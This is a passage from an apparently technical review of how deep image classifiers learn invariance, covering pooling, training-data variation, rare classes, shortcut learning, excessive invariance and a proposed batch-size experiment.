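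In a follow-up paper, *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022), Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues identified two ways networks reduce R. Spatial pooling averages neighbouring positions, using a filter with nearly equal entries. Channel pooling combines channels whose filters are transformed copies of one another, such as rotated ones. To separate the two, they randomly rewired the connections between channels in trained VGG networks but left every filter unchanged, which destroys only channel pooling. R still fell with depth, but by less, so the networks used both. Training on CIFAR-10 made the filters smoother in layers 2 to 6 of an eleven-layer VGG, and training on ImageNet did so in every convolutional layer except the first.

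Spatial pooling also explains why sensitivity to noise rises. The sum of 64 independent noise values of typical size 1 is typically about 8, because positive and negative values mostly cancel. If a ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, nothing cancels. The 64 values then average about 0.4, and their sum is about 26. Tomasini and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which each layer averages pairs of neighbouring activations and halves their number. They calculated that each layer halves the squared sensitivity to deformations and doubles the squared sensitivity to noise.

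Small networks matched these predictions when trained with SGD on an artificial task, deciding whether two bright pixels lay in the same block of a line. Training included weight decay and lasted 500 times as long as the networks needed to fit the data, to reach a solution with small weights. Weight decay may therefore have produced the smooth filters, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of SGD noise.

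A general penalty on sensitivity cannot fully explain these results. Bishop's input-noise penalty acts on every input direction, yet among the networks measured here, the more accurate ones responded more strongly to pixel noise. Tomasini and colleagues found the same pattern after adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images. They reported how sensitivity and test error correlated across architectures at each noise level, but not whether more noise made a given network less sensitive to deformations.

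### Variation in the training data

The earlier conclusion that invariance comes mainly from the data rests on measurements in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. In both, Bouchacourt and colleagues found that training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. Training didn't change average invariance to zooming, and it reduced invariance to rotation and shear. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet both before and after training.

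To find which transformations account for differences between ImageNet images of the same class, one study transformed one image and checked whether its features moved closer to those of another image in its class. The most helpful transformation differed between classes, and 78% of the time it changed appearance rather than geometry. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, which have no natural orientation, it involved rotation. Transformations that the network had become more invariant to during training were much more likely to be among the five most helpful for a class. This supports the view that networks become invariant to what varies within a class, although the test is partly circular because it measured similarity with a trained network's features.

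Trained networks can remain sensitive to image corruptions that were absent from training. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, trained ResNet-18s to recognise eight types of blood cell, with flips, rotations and crops as the only augmentation. They then applied 11 corruptions, such as defocus blur, at five strengths, and measured how the 512 activations of the penultimate layer changed. In networks trained with ordinary weight decay, 61% of the variance caused by the corruptions lay in the directions that carried information about the cell type. There are at most eight such directions, so the share would have been less than 2% if the corruptions had changed the features equally in all 512 directions.

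Kirti and Zylberberg also trained networks with an explicit penalty on variation within each class along the class directions. This reduced the share from 61% to 16.3%. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, while accuracy on clean images stayed close to 97.5%. The features did not become invariant, because the penalty mostly moved the effect of the corruptions into other directions. This made it possible to remove much of the effect after training. They used separate validation images to estimate the ten directions that corruptions changed most, then deleted those directions from the features. Accuracy on corrupted test images increased from 60.9% to 69.3%. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of networks trained without the penalty, because it also deleted information about the cell type.

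### Rare poses and rare classes

A network that had learned the general rule that rotation does not change a digit's identity could apply it to a digit seen in only some orientations. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this on MNIST digits in eight orientations. They removed the upright version of one digit from the training set and kept every orientation of the other nine. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing upright digit than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help.

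Using more closely spaced orientations helped. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which success depends on the distance between classes relative to the spacing between neighbouring orientations. When the spacing is small, a missing 5 lies close to other 5s from training, so the network can classify it correctly by proximity without having learned anything general about rotation. The ensemble theorems are consistent with this failure, since they apply only when the training set contains every transformed copy of every example.

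The same problem arises when some classes have few examples. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of 49 cursive Japanese characters. They made one version with random rotations, one with random background brightness and one with thickened or thinned strokes. The number of training images per class ranged from five to 4,828. To measure invariance, they transformed test images again and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after. The divergence is zero if the prediction stays the same, and about 0.37 if a two-class classifier goes from 90% confidence to 50%.

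For all three nuisances, the classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes, even though the nuisance affected every class in the same way. Showing small classes more often late in training narrowed the gap but did not close it, because it repeated the same few images. The trend also remained when every class had the same number of original characters and only the number of transformed copies differed. Invariance on a class therefore depended mainly on how much of the nuisance its training images covered.

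Zhou and colleagues transferred the invariance explicitly. They trained a generative model to vary an image's background brightness or stroke thickness without giving it the image's class, then used the model to make new training images for the small classes. Classifiers trained with these images were more invariant on those classes and more accurate. The method needs a generative model that can learn the transformation, and they did not try it for rotation because they knew of no similar model that had learned to rotate images.

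### Shortcuts

Some irrelevant features predict the label in the training data. If every training photograph of a dog shows grass, as in an example by Zhou and colleagues, a classifier can use the grass and may fail on a dog indoors. In Kirti and Zylberberg's medical example, traces of a hospital's scanner are correlated with the diagnosis, so a model works less well at other hospitals. Relying on such features is called shortcut learning. Because grass and scanner traces predict the label in these datasets, they do not meet the definition of a nuisance, I(y;n) = 0, and Achille and Soatto's inequality does not limit how much information a representation keeps about them.

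The two-input model shows why noise does not remove a shortcut. Suppose the target is y = x₁, where x₁ is the dog's shape, and the background x₂ equals 3x₁ in every training example. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, so the background supplies 90% of the output. For a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −3, the model outputs −0.8 instead of 1.

Every example's gradient points along (1, 3), so SGD noise cannot shift weight from the background to the shape, and this noise vanishes once the fit is perfect. Adding equal noise to both inputs shrinks both weights but preserves their ratio. Dropout on the inputs makes the two contributions equal, so half the output still comes from the background. Adding noise only to x₂, the background input, solves the problem by driving w₂ to zero and w₁ to one, but this requires knowing in advance that the background is the shortcut.

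More data does not stop a network from relying on the background if the background remains correlated with the label. Suppose the shape and background each equal the label plus independent noise, and the label and both noise terms have variance 1. The best linear predictor then gives the shape and background a weight of 1/3 each. Using the background is correct here because it improves predictions, and only data in which the correlation is weaker or absent can provide evidence against relying on it.

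### Ignoring what matters

A network that relies on a shortcut may also ignore the features that define the class. Suppose both shape and background always match a one-bit label in training. A representation of the background alone is then sufficient and minimal, and contains no information about any nuisance, so it satisfies the 2017 theory even though it ignores shape.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that a classifier can ignore changes that make one image look like another. They built an invertible network, so the image can be recovered from its last layer, which contains as many numbers as the image. The classifier uses only ten of these numbers for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet. They combined the numbers that the classifier uses from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards.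 The resulting pictures looked like the second image but gave exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard ResNet-18, so the failure was not due to a poor classifier. By optimisation, they also found images that produced this failure in an ordinary ResNet-152.

In a simpler test, the network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It classified every example correctly, but in some directions a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A new classifier trained on the values the output left out did not have this weakness in the same region, so the hidden layers had kept the relevant information and only the output did not use it.

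Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which does not reward the network for including other evidence for the class once the numbers that the classifier uses predict the training labels. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers while training the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all the information about the class into the numbers that the main classifier uses.

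Training against small perturbations can increase excessive invariance. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist every pixel change up to a fixed size were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction, including some changes within that size. Isotropic input noise carries a similar risk because it reduces the network's reliance on useful inputs that vary only weakly.

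Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for image changes that barely affect a network's responses, without choosing a transformation first. They studied 77 output units of a ResNet-50, each of which responds to one ImageNet class. Starting from an image that strongly activates a unit, they searched for images that differ from it as much as possible, as measured in a chosen layer, but keep the unit's activation nearly the same. An image generator trained on natural photographs produced the candidates, so the search covered only images that it can generate.

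In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, the search in pixel space found images at an average Euclidean distance of 271 from the original, out of a maximum of 388, and these lowered the unit's activation by 34%. When the search was instead for small changes with a large effect, a distance of 72 removed the activation completely. The unit was very tolerant in some directions and very sensitive in others, which a single average sensitivity would not show.

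The type of change depended on the layer:

- In pixel space, the images differed mainly in brightness and contrast.
- In a middle layer, they differed in texture and colour.
- In a late layer, they differed in pose or in the number of objects.

These measurements show how much the output unit tolerates changes in each layer. They do not show that the layers themselves ignore those changes, because the method searches for images that the chosen layer represents very differently.

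Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. If people no longer recognise the object, the unit is tolerating changes that matter. People recognised more of the images from the adversarially trained network than from a standard ResNet-50. The advantage was largest for changes in pixel space and shrank in later layers, because recognition fell with depth for the adversarially trained network but rose for the standard one. For a vision transformer, they used other networks instead of people to classify the images, and these networks also recognised images from the middle and late layers more easily than those from pixel space. These results are compatible with Jacobsen's, because Jacobsen tested small changes designed to alter the class, while Tausani and colleagues searched for very large changes of any kind.

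### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the batch size, the learning rate or the strength of injected noise and then measures how a network's features respond to a specific transformation. The experiments described earlier do not do this either. Ma and Ying measured only the whole input gradient, Achille and Soatto varied an explicit penalty in their cluttered-digit experiment, and Huang and colleagues averaged out SGD noise instead of varying it.

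A direct test would train the same network many times with plain SGD and no augmentation, changing only the batch size. One set of runs would use no weight decay, and another would use a fixed positive value. Small batches give more updates per epoch, so the test would have to compare the networks both at equal training loss and after equal numbers of steps. Every run should end with the same short phase of large batches and a low learning rate, because the random movement of the weights could otherwise increase sensitivity and hide a lasting improvement.

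Two further sets of runs would help identify the cause. The first would change the learning rate and batch size together, keeping their ratio fixed. If the effect depends on the strength of SGD noise, the results should hardly change. The second would use the full gradient and add artificial noise, first with the same covariance as SGD noise and then with equal strength in every direction. A test of injected noise would keep the optimiser fixed and vary only the strength of the noise on the inputs or activations.

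The images should contain nuisances that the experimenter controls, such as a coloured strip along one edge and the position of the object. In separate datasets, each nuisance would vary independently of the label, stay constant, or match the label. For every layer, the experimenter would change only the nuisance and divide the squared change in the features by the typical squared distance between two images. The experimenter should report the response to pixel noise separately, because a ratio like R can fall when the response to noise rises. A new classifier trained to identify the nuisance from each layer's features would show whether they still contain that information.

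The argument by Beneventano and colleagues implies that, in such a test, smaller batches should weaken the first layer's response to the strip if the labels are noisy and the strip varies independently of them. Smaller batches should not have this effect if the strip is constant, and should not remove the response if the strip matches the label. They should also not make the first layer ignore the object's position, because position does not correspond to one fixed direction in the input. If smaller batches made later layers less sensitive to position, SGD noise would be producing an invariance that the theorems about shrinking weights do not explain.
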